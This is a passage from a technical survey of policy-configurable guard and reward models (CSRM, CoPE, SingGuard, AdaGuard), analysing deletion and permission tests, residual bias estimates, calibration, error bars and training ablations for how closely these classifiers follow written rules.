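Some of GPT-5.5's errors at L0 do suggest that it reacted to the general impression a conversation gave. One rule forbids giving exact deadlines for deleting biometric data. GPT-5.5 listed this rule as violated, although the chatbot had only said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps". Ignoring a qualifier such as "exact" accounted for 58% of the errors on distractors that Zhang and colleagues sampled. In another case, the chatbot rejected the idea, which it said some people might hold, of crediting an AI as a co-author,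 but GPT-5.5 treated the mention as an endorsement. These errors resemble those that Sadhu and colleagues found in compliance detectors. They come from matching a subject to a rule, which can happen whether or not common norms cover that subject.

A modified L2 could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would write pairs of rules with the same length, structure and invented terms. One rule in each pair would lead to the verdict that common norms favour, and the other to the opposite verdict. Difficulty reading the rules should reduce accuracy on both about equally. If models did much worse on the rules that oppose common norms, that would be evidence of bias.

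### Images under five policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduces SafeEditBench, which uses a similar design for images. It applies five policies to the same images, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. These labels are unrelated to SafePyramid's levels. L3 and L4 roughly match mainstream standards, while L1 and L5 deliberately depart from them. L2 accepts sexually suggestive images but forbids extremely violent ones, and L5 forbids any picture of a kiss. Human annotators labelled every image under every policy.

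The images come in 62 pairs. One image in each pair contains something harmful, and the other is a copy in which an image-editing model has removed or changed only that part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. A model that flags both images under a policy that forbids only the weapon is probably reacting to the rest of the scene. Because the two images differ in only one known way, the pairs provide some of the precision that benchmarks with whole policies usually lack.

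The policies differ in many respects at once, so if a model judges an image correctly under L3 and wrongly under L5, the benchmark can't show which sentence of L5 the model misapplied. An edited image may also violate L5 for a reason unrelated to the edit, such as a couple embracing in the background.

The scores for each policy also need a baseline. No image is unsafe under L1, so a model that labels everything safe gets a perfect score there. Under L5, where 59% of the images are unsafe, the same model would get only 41% right. So a high score under L1 is informative only if the model also flags the right images under L5. Song and colleagues' paired score includes this requirement.

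## Calculating residual bias from test results

Editing one rule produces two unsafe rates for the same responses, one under the strict configuration and one under the edited one. Researchers can combine these rates in several ways to estimate how far a model's verdicts depend on its configuration. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of edit. For CSRM, the same formula gives about 15% with one edit and 84% with another.

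### Measures based on verdicts

Let s be the unsafe rate on target cases under the strict configuration and e the rate after the edit. The simplest measure is e, the remaining unsafe rate, which should be 0 if the edited configuration permits all the target cases. But a model that misses many violations under the strict configuration will have a low e whether or not it responds to the edit. The flip rate avoids this problem by counting only cases that the model flagged at first.

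To correct for general leniency, a researcher can subtract the non-target shift:

net target change = (s − e) − non-target shift.

The table applies these measures to the rates that Jiang and colleagues report for CSRM.

| Measure | Rule deleted | Content permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining unsafe rate, e | 0.718 | 0.135 |
| Fall in the unsafe rate, s − e | 0.125 | 0.708 |
| Net target change | 0.105 | 0.668 |
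| Fall as a share of the strict rate, (s − e) / s | 0.15 | 0.84 |

The last row equals the flip rate if no answer changed from safe to unsafe.

Subtracting the non-target shift assumes that general leniency would lower the unsafe rate equally in both groups. That is doubtful if the model labelled most non-target cases safe from the start, because their unsafe rate then has little room to fall. The best control cases violate another rule on the list and have about the same strict rate as the target cases. Jiang and colleagues report non-target shifts of 0.02 and 0.04 but don't specify whether the rate fell or rose. If it rose, the shifts should be added instead of subtracted, and the net changes would be 0.145 and 0.748.

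### A model with two sources of verdicts

A simple model turns these rates into an estimate of residual bias. It is only an illustration, not a published method. Suppose that a share g of the model's verdicts on target cases follows the configuration and the rest follow common norms. Under the strict configuration, both sources favour "unsafe", and the model flags a share s of the cases. After the edit, the configuration favours "safe" and common norms still favour "unsafe". Only the share 1 − g still produces unsafe verdicts, so

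e = (1 − g) × s, and therefore g = 1 − e / s.

The residual bias is 1 − g. For CSRM, the deletion test gives g = 1 − 0.718 / 0.843, or about 0.15, and the allow test gives g = 1 − 0.135 / 0.843, or about 0.84.

This calculation assumes that both sources detect violations equally well. Without that assumption, let a be the share of target cases that the configuration-following verdicts flag under the strict configuration, and c the share that common norms flag. Then

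s = g × a + (1 − g) × c and e = (1 − g) × c.

Since neither a nor c can exceed 1, g must lie between s − e and 1 − e. For CSRM, that range is 0.125 to 0.282 after deletion and 0.708 to 0.865 after permission. The ranges don't overlap, so unequal detection can't explain the difference between the two estimates.

A researcher could estimate c directly by scoring the target cases with no rules in the prompt. This would also show whether the two-source model suits the case. It doesn't suit the three reward models that Li and colleagues tested, because c was close to 0 for each of them.

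Psychologists have used similar reasoning to study memory. People may recognise a word because they recollect seeing it or because it feels familiar. *Attention, memory and consciousness* describes how Larry Jacoby separated these influences in 1991 by comparing a condition in which recollection and familiarity favour the same answer with one in which they favour opposite answers. The strict and edited configurations correspond to these two conditions. Jacoby's method assumes that the two processes are independent, which he proposed checking by testing whether the estimate for one stays constant while the other varies. A similar check on g fails badly for CSRM, since the edit changes the estimate from 0.15 to 0.84.

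### Why one model has several values of g

The most likely explanation is that g combines two abilities. A model has to let a written rule override common norms, and after a deletion it also has to treat the missing rule as permission. If d is the share of configuration-following verdicts that treat a missing rule as permission, the deletion test measures g × d and the allow test measures only g. For CSRM, d would be 0.148 / 0.840, or about 0.18.

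Overlapping rules could also lower the deletion estimate, because "unsafe" remains correct when another rule covers the answer. If this happens in a share o of the flagged cases, a model that follows its configuration perfectly can score at most 1 − o. The same limit applies in the allow test if the other rules stay the same. CSRM scored 0.84 there, so o can be at most 0.16, and correcting for it would raise the deletion estimate from 0.15 to at most 0.18. Overlap could explain more of the gap if CSRM treats a specific permission as an exception to a broad prohibition, which would be reasonable.

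A third value of g comes from the 599 answers that Jiang and colleagues used in their contradiction experiment. CSRM labelled 545 of them unsafe under the prohibition and 10 under the permission, so g = 1 − 10 / 545, or 0.98. The edit was nominally the same as in the allow test, but the estimated residual bias was 2% instead of 16%. For LPG-4B, the flip rates on regulatory cases correspond to a g of about 0.45 for deletion and 0.07 for permission. Common norms hardly apply to those cases, so 1 − g doesn't measure bias toward such norms there.

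Anyone reporting g therefore needs to state the edit, the kind of content, the other rules in the prompt and the default for unlisted content. For example, "In the allow test on BeaverTails, g was 0.84, with unlisted content safe by default" is accurate, but shortening it to "CSRM follows its configuration 84% of the time" would be misleading.

Combining several tests into one score creates further problems. Weng and colleagues propose a Policy Invariance Score, which starts at 1 and subtracts penalties for three faults:

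score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × U), with a minimum of 0.

E is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites, set to 0 if negative. D is the share of changes in the expected direction when a lenient policy replaces a strict one. U is the share of all flips that occur on clear-cut cases after an equivalent rewrite.

GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, meaning that rewriting the policy caused no more flips than rerunning the same prompt. All its changes under the lenient policy went in the expected direction. It still scored only 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70. Its whole penalty came from U, which was 31%. U is a share of flips, not of cases, so GPT-5.6-sol may have lost almost half of its score because of chance flips.

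The score also does not reflect how many verdicts the lenient policy changed. A judge that changed one verdict out of 200 in the right direction would get the same D as GPT-5.6-sol, which changed 118. Rankings depend on the policy too. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate under the main policy and the highest under a second one. Weng and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the separate components and testing judges under the policy they will apply.

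### Changes in reward that verdicts miss

All the measures so far count labels, so they miss changes in reward that don't cross the threshold, and these changes matter for reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues' average rewards show how much CSRM's reward changes when a permission replaces a prohibition. The table gives log-odds for the larger categories and one small one, plus an average over all 599 answers, calculated from the results for each category.

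| Category | Cases | Forbidden | Permitted | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 166 | −1.38 | +3.62 | 5.00 |
| Unethical | 136 | −0.74 | +4.10 | 4.84 |
| Privacy | 68 | −2.02 | +5.23 | 7.25 |
| Controversial topics | 57 | −0.01 | +4.79 | 4.80 |
| Financial crime | 35 | −0.70 | +3.85 | 4.55 |
| Misinformation | 16 | +1.52 | +4.90 | 3.38 |
| All categories | 599 | −0.91 | +4.14 | 5.05 |

A rise of 5.05 multiplies the odds of "safe" by about 150. But the average reward is far above zero for permitted answers and only slightly below zero for forbidden ones. For controversial topics, the average under the prohibition is almost exactly zero, even though CSRM labelled 89.5% of the answers unsafe. The few it labelled safe must have had high enough rewards to offset the rest.

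This makes it unlikely that the deletion test missed a large change in reward. If the flagged answers in that test were also only slightly below zero, raising all their rewards by 2 would probably have changed the labels of far more than 15% of them.

A reward of zero may not be the exact boundary between the labels, since three terrorism answers labelled unsafe had a positive average reward. This is possibly because the reward adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, whereas the label may come from the single most likely word. Researchers comparing rewards with labels should use the same rule for both.

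Rewards can also reveal bias that remains when every label is correct. Suppose a configuration permits violent stories, and the reward model labels them all safe but consistently scores them below peaceful ones. Training would still steer the language model away from violence. A suitable measure is

reward gap = average R of harmless responses − average R of permitted target responses,

with both groups scored under the same edited configuration. A gap near zero means that the reward model doesn't penalise the permitted content.

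Jiang and colleagues don't report the rewards of harmless responses, but their categories can be roughly compared with each other. With a permission in place, CSRM labelled less than 1% of both the violence and the privacy answers unsafe. The average reward was 1.61 lower for violence than for privacy, which corresponds to odds of "safe" about five times lower. This could be a leftover bias against violence, or the two permissions may have been worded differently. How much the gap matters depends on the scale of the reward. The two averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.974 and 0.995, and this difference would hardly affect training if the reward were the probability itself.

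### Pairs of stricter and looser rules

Another way to test the reward is to keep the response fixed and check whether it scores higher under a looser version of a rule. A model that ignores its configuration gives the response the same reward under both versions, so it can do no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues built two test sets for this, BeaverTails-Aug and WildGuardMix-Aug, named after the datasets that supplied the conversations.

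Jiang and colleagues had a language model divide each harm category into subcategories and rank these by severity. The model then wrote a series of guidelines, the loosest forbidding only the most severe subcategories and each stricter one forbidding more. The results were unreliable, and a guideline meant to be looser sometimes led to more verdicts of "unsafe". They therefore tested each pair of guidelines with a classifier. They counted the conversations it flagged under the looser guideline (n) and how many of those it also flagged under the stricter one (k). If the two guidelines are ordered correctly, k should be close to n.

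They kept a pair only if they could be confident that the true rate of agreement was above 95%. For this they used the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the lowest true rate at which k or more agreements out of n would still occur at least 5% of the time. When all n agree, the bound L satisfies Lⁿ = 0.05, so

L = 0.05^(1/n).

With 58 agreements out of 58, L is 0.9497, which is just too low. With 59 out of 59, it is 0.9505, so a test needs at least 59 conversations to pass. One disagreement raises the minimum to 93, and two raise it to 124.

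This requirement affects which rules remain in the data. Jiang and colleagues sampled at most 200 violating conversations per category from BeaverTails and 100 from WildGuardMix. A looser guideline that leads to fewer than 59 unsafe verdicts can't pass, however clear the order is. Every looser guideline in WildGuardMix-Aug must therefore still forbid most of the sampled conversations, at least according to the classifier. The pairs mainly test moderate differences in strictness and can't include a blanket permission.

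The filter also accepts two guidelines that mean the same thing, because a classifier that flags the same conversations under both produces perfect agreement. Jiang and colleagues checked 100 of the retained pairs by hand and found that 85% had the intended order.

| Model | BeaverTails-Aug | WildGuardMix-Aug |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.651 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.605 | 0.598 |
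| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.640 | 0.580 |
| CSRM | 0.782 | 0.648 |

CSRM gave the higher reward under the looser guideline in 78% of cases in one set and 65% in the other. It had an advantage over the other models because its training pairs and the test pairs came from the same process. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the results as evidence that CSRM would do equally well on pairs made in another way. The average difference in reward between the two guidelines was about 0.8 in both sets, far less than the 5.05 between a prohibition and a permission.

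The intended answer isn't always the only reasonable one. If both guidelines forbid a response, a careful reader would call it a violation under either and might give it the same score. The test counts equal scores as a failure because it requires a higher reward under the looser guideline. That requirement is useful if the reward should reflect how serious a violation is, but a model can follow both guidelines correctly without meeting it.

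### Calibration

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) gives the example of weather forecasts, which are perfectly calibrated if it rains on exactly 10% of the days with a forecast of 10%, and the same holds for every other forecast. For CSRM to be calibrated, 80% of the responses with a "safe" probability of 0.8 should be acceptable under the configuration.

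The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). If f is the predicted probability and μ(f) the actual frequency among cases with that prediction,

ECE = the average of |μ(f) − f|.

Few cases share the same prediction, so researchers normally sort predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each bin. The result can depend heavily on the width of the bins, and a tiny change in a prediction can move it into another bin. Smooth calibration error (smECE) replaces the bins with a weighted average in which nearby predictions count more. The calculation sets the amount of smoothing automatically, and a perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

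CSRM was very well calibrated on BeaverTails, with an smECE of 0.017, compared with 0.119 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.144 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This doesn't conflict with the deletion test, because the model can be well calibrated under one configuration and badly calibrated under another. After the deletion, every target answer is acceptable under CSRM's labelling convention, yet CSRM labelled 71.8% of them unsafe. If it gave each of those a "safe" probability below 0.5, those predictions were too low by more than 0.5, and the calibration error on the target cases must be at least 0.718 × 0.5, or about 0.36.

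Pooling configurations can hide the problem completely. Suppose a model ignores its rules and gives every disputed response a 0.5 probability of being acceptable. One configuration permits all these responses and another forbids them all. Across both, half of the responses are acceptable, so the model appears perfectly calibrated, although its error under each configuration is 0.5. CSRM's smECE of 0.076 on CoSApien combines five policies, so separate figures for each would be more informative.

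Calibration can vary widely even when the rules stay the same. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found that they tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard 3's calibration error was 11.1% on one set of responses and 32.3% on BeaverTails. The researchers reduced some of the error with temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant. For a model with two labels, this makes the probabilities less extreme but leaves each one on the same side of 0.5, so it doesn't change the verdicts or any estimate of g based on them.

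### Error bars

Small samples are an obvious problem in the results for individual categories. CSRM labelled none of the three terrorism answers unsafe when the configuration permitted the content. The usual formula for the standard error of a rate r measured on n cases is

SE = √(r × (1 − r) / n).

With r = 0, this gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies that three cases are enough to determine the rate exactly. The more realistic 95% Clopper–Pearson interval extends from 0 to 71%, so the true unsafe rate could be higher than one half. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a researcher would need at least 59 answers, all labelled safe.

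Comparing the same answers under two configurations makes better use of the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference for each test question and then the standard error of those differences. For an edit, let u be the number of answers that change from unsafe to safe and w the number that change the other way. Then

fall in the unsafe rate = (u − w) / n

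SE = √(u + w − (u − w)² / n) / n.

If CSRM's deletion test had used 599 answers and all the changes had been from unsafe to safe, the standard error would be 0.014. Treating the two rates as coming from separate samples would raise it to 0.024. The deletion and allow tests would differ clearly in either case. Even with only 100 answers, the intervals for g would be roughly 0.07 to 0.22 and 0.76 to 0.92.

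Publishing u and w is better than publishing only the net fall, because the same net fall can be strong or weak evidence that the edit had an effect. A net fall of 12 in 100 answers could mean 12 changes to "safe" and none to "unsafe". If the edit had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tests. The same net fall could also come from 30 changes one way and 18 the other, which would happen by chance in about one test in nine. For the terrorism answers, even three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

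These formulas assume that answers are independent, but the model may make the same mistake on every answer to a given question. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error up to three times larger. With a factor of three, 599 answers would provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To estimate uncertainty for paraphrased questions, it resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. Tests that reword the same rule several times need similar treatment.

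Using probabilities instead of labels can also reduce the noise. In one of Miller's examples, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding each one to 0 or 1 triples the variance, so a test that counts labels needs three times as many cases for the same precision. CSRM produces a probability for every response, so the test could use probabilities without extra work. However, the average probability and the share of unsafe labels measure slightly different things.

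Missing verdicts create uncertainty that the standard error doesn't include. In Weng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash returned unreadable output for 153 comparisons between original and rewritten policies. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% without those comparisons and 26.6% if all of them counted as flips.

### Wrong labels

More cases don't help if their labels are wrong. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites a study that found that an average of 3.4% of labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, and that correcting them changed the ranking of models. Safety labels are probably less reliable. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), BeaverTails annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe in only 81.68% of cases. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, that level of agreement means each is right about 90% of the time.

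The effect on g depends on the kind of error. Suppose 10 of 100 supposed violations are harmless, and a model with a g of 0.5 makes no other mistakes. It flags 90 answers under the strict configuration and 45 after the edit. The unsafe rate falls by 0.45 instead of 0.50, but g is still 1 − 45 / 90, or 0.5. The harmless answers lower both rates in the same proportion, so they don't change g, which is an advantage over using the simple fall.

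The error from missing a second violation doesn't cancel out in the calculation. If 10 of the 100 answers also violate a rule that stays in the configuration, a model that follows its rules perfectly still flags those 10 after the edit, so its g appears to be 0.9.

Wrong labels also limit the scores on pairs of stricter and looser rules. Suppose that 15% of the pairs in BeaverTails-Aug are in the wrong order, as the manual check suggests, and that a model's errors are unrelated to those in the labels. If the model is right about the true order with probability q, its measured accuracy is

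0.85 × q + 0.15 × (1 − q).

CSRM's accuracy of 0.782 then corresponds to a q of about 0.90. If the doubtful pairs are really ties, on which the model is right half the time, q is about 0.83. The check covered only 100 pairs, so the error rate could be from 9% to 24%.

If annotators rejudge the cases under the edited configuration, they should include cases where the model gave the expected verdict. Rechecking only its apparent mistakes would correct the wrong labels that count against the model but leave those that count in its favour, making the residual bias look smaller than it is.

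## Training experiments that change how closely models follow rules

Testing a finished model can show that it ignores its rules, but seldom shows why. Researchers can learn more by training several versions of a model that differ in one respect and comparing the results. How closely a model follows its rules depends heavily on whether the training data includes responses whose correct label changes when the rules change.

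### How training teaches a model to ignore its rules

If every training example for a guard model includes the same list of rules, the list doesn't help predict the label. A model that recognises the forbidden content can label every example correctly without using the list. Its training results look the same as those of a model that uses the list each time, and the two differ only when an operator supplies new rules.

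Giving each example a different list doesn't solve the problem by itself. Li and colleagues did this when training LPG, but the labels still didn't depend on the lists.

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how much a model loses by ignoring its rules. Let m(x) be the share of training examples with response x that have the label "unsafe". A model that doesn't read the rules has to give x the same label every time, so the best it can do is choose the more common one. Its highest possible training accuracy is

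A = the average of max(m(x), 1 − m(x)) over all training examples.

If every response has the same label under all of its lists, A is 100% and the model loses no accuracy. A falls to 50%, no better than guessing, when every response is unsafe under half of its lists.

### Dropping categories at random

Inan and colleagues used an early remedy when they trained Llama Guard in 2023. According to Jiang and colleagues, the method drops random categories from the list in the prompt and changes a harmful answer's label to "safe" if none of the remaining categories covers it. The same answer can therefore appear with either label.

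Dropping a rule can only change a response's label from unsafe to safe. Suppose half of the training responses are harmless and the other half each break one rule, which the method drops half of the time. Then m is 0.5 for the harmful responses and 0 for the harmless ones, so A is 75%. Training therefore rewards checking the list of rules only when a response looks harmful. It doesn't teach the model to enforce an unusual rule, such as a publisher's ban on mentioning pork.

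### Adding rules that make safe responses unsafe

Jiang and colleagues' configuration augmentation changes labels in both directions. For each conversation, a reasoning model writes two categories that aren't in the original configuration p. One of them, p⁺, makes the conversation unsafe, and the other, p⁻, makes it acceptable. The researchers then drop random categories from p and may insert p⁺, p⁻ or both, which gives a new configuration p′. If V is the set of categories in p that the conversation violates, the label is

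"unsafe" if p′ contains p⁺ or any category in V, and "safe" otherwise.

Suppose a configuration covers violence and hate speech. The story about friends drinking beer violates neither category, so V is empty. The reasoning model might write a ban on alcohol as p⁺ and a rule permitting stories about social drinking as p⁻.

| Categories in p′ | Label |
|---|---|
| Violence, hate speech | Safe |
| Violence, ban on alcohol | Unsafe |
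| Hate speech, permission for social drinking | Safe |
| Violence, ban on alcohol, permission for social drinking | Unsafe |

The story never changes, so the model needs the list to get all four labels right.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to conversations from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, a similar dataset of labelled prompts and responses. They produced one configuration of each kind per conversation, about 260,000 examples in total, which make up 40% of CSRM's classification data. If dropping categories again removes a violated one half of the time, harmless responses count as unsafe in half of their examples and harmful responses in three quarters of theirs, so A falls to about 63%.

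This design may also explain why CSRM responded weakly to deletions. If each conversation had one configuration with p⁺ and one with p⁻, a harmful conversation could be "safe" only when its list contained a written permission. CSRM could then have learned to detect the permission rather than the absence of a prohibition. The method's general description also allows lists with neither category, so this is only a guess. Counting the harmful training examples with no applicable rule and no permission would test it.

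### What CSRM loses without the augmentation

Jiang and colleagues trained one version of CSRM without configuration augmentation. Another version also lacked the strictness-ordered pairs of guidelines. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Training | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 0.762 | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Neither augmentation | 0.898 | 0.936 | 0.824 | 0.668 |
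| Strictness pairs only | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.815 | 0.692 |
| Both (CSRM) | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.758 |

Without configuration augmentation, CSRM's F1 fell from 0.946 to 0.815 on CoSApien and from 0.758 to 0.692 on DynaBench. On CoSApien, that left it no better than its starting model. But F1 hardly changed on BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, whose categories were familiar from training, so tests on those two datasets alone would not have shown the benefit of augmentation.

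Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows the same blind spot. They repeated the training on a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, and varied a setting that controls how far apart the rewards for a strict and a loose guideline should be. Raising this setting from 0 to 0.5 left F1 on BeaverTails almost unchanged (0.830 and 0.829) but lowered it on CoSApien from 0.890 to 0.842.

With the augmentation, CSRM ranked responses slightly less well on familiar rules, a decline that F1 doesn't reflect. The area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.980 to 0.965 on BeaverTails and from 0.985 to 0.951 on WildGuardMix.

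The experiment doesn't show whether changing labels in both directions works better than Llama Guard's method. Configuration augmentation both drops and inserts categories, and Jiang and colleagues don't report a version that only drops them. They say inserting p⁺ improves calibration and the ordering of pairs, but the results for the whole augmentation are mixed. Calibration error fell on BeaverTails and CoSApien but rose on WildGuardMix. Accuracy on ordered pairs rose by two points on one test set and fell by up to a point on two others.

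Removing the augmentation also removed 260,000 training examples. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the drop on CoSApien, because the removed examples reused existing conversations and scores on familiar rules stayed the same.

### Contradictory Example Training

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) took the idea of changing labels further. CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator, is a 9-billion-parameter guard model for moderating online platforms. It reads a policy and a text and outputs 1 or 0 to indicate whether the text violates the policy. Its training method, Contradictory Example Training, presents the same text under several policies that require different labels.

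The researchers covered seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each area they wrote a moderate policy and four variations of it, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five small edits to each of the five policies, for example by removing one group from the list that a hate-speech policy protects. They left the rest of the wording unchanged, so a difference of a few words could reverse a label.

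The method requires policies that leave little to judgment. If a policy prohibits only "offensive content about protected groups", a model can guess the label from general ideas about what is offensive. A policy that defines the prohibited acts and lists the protected groups makes guessing harder, especially if the definition or the list is unusual. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore aimed for policies that independent readers would apply with an agreement of at least 0.9.

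Chakrabarti and colleagues say that the contradictory labels make it "impossible" for a model to succeed through cultural heuristics, but this depends on how many of the texts change label between policies. Suppose 60% of the texts are so mild or so extreme that all five policies agree. The other 40% are violations under one, two, three or four of the policies, in equal numbers. A model that always gives each text its more common label across the policies is right 70% of the time on these texts. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%. The paper doesn't report how many of its texts changed label.

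The table gives F1 scores for the five areas with published results. Ethos is an outside benchmark of hate speech, and the other rows use the researchers' own test data.

| Area | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 74% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | 49% | – | – |
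| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% | – | 52% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, in every row. It scored 84% on Ethos, but Llama Guard 3, which mostly applies its own fixed categories, scored 83%, so Ethos evidently requires little attention to the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues take CoPE's Ethos score as a sign of strong generalisation to unseen policies, but its much larger lead over Llama Guard 3 on their own hate-speech data, 91% to 74%, is better evidence. The tests on that data used texts and policy variations new to CoPE, although the variations came from the same process as the training policies.

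None of these results isolates the effect of the contradictions. Chakrabarti and colleagues didn't train a version on the same texts with one policy per area, and they didn't test Gemma 2 9B, the model they trained to make CoPE. A large set of carefully labelled examples might have produced some of the improvement by itself.

### Counterfactual policies in SingGuard

A policy counterfactual is an edited policy paired with unchanged content and a new label. *SingGuard* describes several kinds of edit, such as adding an exemption, narrowing a rule or requiring stronger evidence of intent. The developers also gave some prompts the full list of rules and others a subset, a single irrelevant rule or a short summary under new titles. These changes discourage the model from relying on a rule's position or title.

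In the test of changed policies, half of the content is harmful under SingGuard's default rules and half is harmless. Each example comes with a list of rules. In each group, half of the lists contain a rule that the content violates, and the others contain only irrelevant rules. Each of the four combinations has 500 examples. The table compares SingGuard in its slow mode, which checks each rule in writing, with the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

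| Content under the default rules | Violated rule in the list | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B correct | SingGuard correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Harmful | No | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Harmless | Yes | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmless | No | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

SingGuard was 19 points better at enforcing a new rule against normally harmless content. It was no better at accepting harmful content that no rule covered, which is the situation a deletion test creates.

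However, Qwen3-VL-8B's 73.8% partly reflects a tendency to answer "safe", since it missed almost half of the violations in the top row. A fairer comparison is how much each model's rate of "unsafe" answers rises when the list includes a violated rule. For harmful content, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 26.2% to 52.4%, or 26 points, while SingGuard's rose from 27.8% to 75.8%, or 48 points. By this measure, SingGuard depended much more on its rules, although it still flagged more than a quarter of the harmful content when no listed rule was violated.

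The cases with and without a violated rule may not use the same content, so these differences aren't flip rates. The paper's main text also doesn't state that the developers trained SingGuard from Qwen3-VL-8B. Their ablation compares stages of training rather than kinds of data. Average accuracy across the four groups was 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 70.9% for SingGuard after supervised training, and 74.2% after reinforcement learning that concentrated on changed rules. Both stages included policy counterfactuals, so the results don't show how much the counterfactuals contributed.

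### AdaGuard and changes in behaviour

AdaGuard judges records of what an AI agent did, such as sending a document or changing a file. *AdaGuard* combines policy counterfactuals with behavioural counterfactuals, which keep the policy and change the record. An agent that attempts a transfer and fails has broken a rule against attempting transfers but not one against completing them. A model has to read both the rule and the record to tell these cases apart.

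The training data also includes edits that shouldn't change the judgment. The developers reordered the rules, gave them new identifiers and added relevant rules that the agent hadn't violated. AdaGuard must list the identifiers of the violated rules. Because the identifiers vary between policies, it can't produce the right list from the record alone.

Its reinforcement learning rewards partly correct lists. An exact list earns 1. If the set of rules is wrong, the reward before a small penalty for length is

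−0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq,

where F_set is the F1 score for the listed rules and F_seq is a similar score that also takes their order into account. If the agent violated two rules and the model lists one of them, both scores are 2/3 and the reward is about 0.33. If it lists none, the reward is −0.5.

The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a record broke any rule. AdaGuard's developers created the AdaptiveSafety test set themselves, and they trained AdaGuard from models in the Qwen3Guard-Gen family.

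| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 59.00% | 51.57% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.90% | 51.93% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.30% | 74.22% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.10% | 80.11% |
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.60% | 51.38% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.30% | 71.82% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.50% | 76.80% |

On DynaBench, which is DynaGuard's own benchmark, DynaGuard leads AdaGuard by two to three points when the models are the same size. The gap is wider between DynaGuard-8B (80.11%) and AdaGuard-4B (71.82%), but DynaGuard-8B is twice as large. On AdaptiveSafety, AdaGuard-8B leads DynaGuard-8B by 25 points, though most of that test consists of agent records, and DynaGuard was built for conversations.

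Comparing AdaGuard with its starting models is more informative. Labelling everything compliant would score 50.8% on DynaBench, and before this training the 4B and 8B models barely exceeded that because they caught only about 2% of violations. Training raised their accuracy by 20 and 25 points respectively on a benchmark with a different set of rules.

The results for the smallest model, AdaGuard-0.6B, raise a concern similar to the one from CSRM's ablation. The model scored 82.6% on AdaptiveSafety but only 51.4% on DynaBench, where it flagged most conversations whether or not they broke a rule. Training on varied policies had made it accurate on familiar kinds of cases, but that accuracy did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

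Most of the improvement came from supervised training. Reinforcement learning raised AdaGuard-8B's accuracy on DynaBench from 74.77% to 76.80% but lowered AdaGuard-4B's from 72.56% to 71.82%. The developers ran each evaluation once and say they still need controlled ablations to determine which training choices produced the gains. The most useful ablation here would be a version trained without policy counterfactuals.

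### Whether fine-tuning erodes rule-following

Li and colleagues claim that fine-tuning on policies "eroded" the ability to follow them. Their main evidence is DynaGuard-8B's low flip rate after deletions, but they didn't compare it with the starting model's rate. Their shuffling test also gives the claim little support, since DynaGuard-8B kept its verdict more often than Qwen3-4B did.

Jiang and colleagues' ablation provides better evidence because it compares one model before and after training. On CoSApien, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.973 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without configuration augmentation left F1 at about 0.81 but lowered the area to 0.886, which means the model became worse at ranking responses under unfamiliar policies. Fine-tuning with the augmentation raised the area to 0.987.

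F1 on DynaBench follows the same pattern, although the starting model's score may come from a different procedure.

Fine-tuning can weaken rule-following, but it doesn't have to. For CSRM, the outcome depended on whether the training included configurations that changed the labels. Lim and colleagues introduced varied rubrics gradually and found that the order of the training material may matter too.

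### Norms in generated rules

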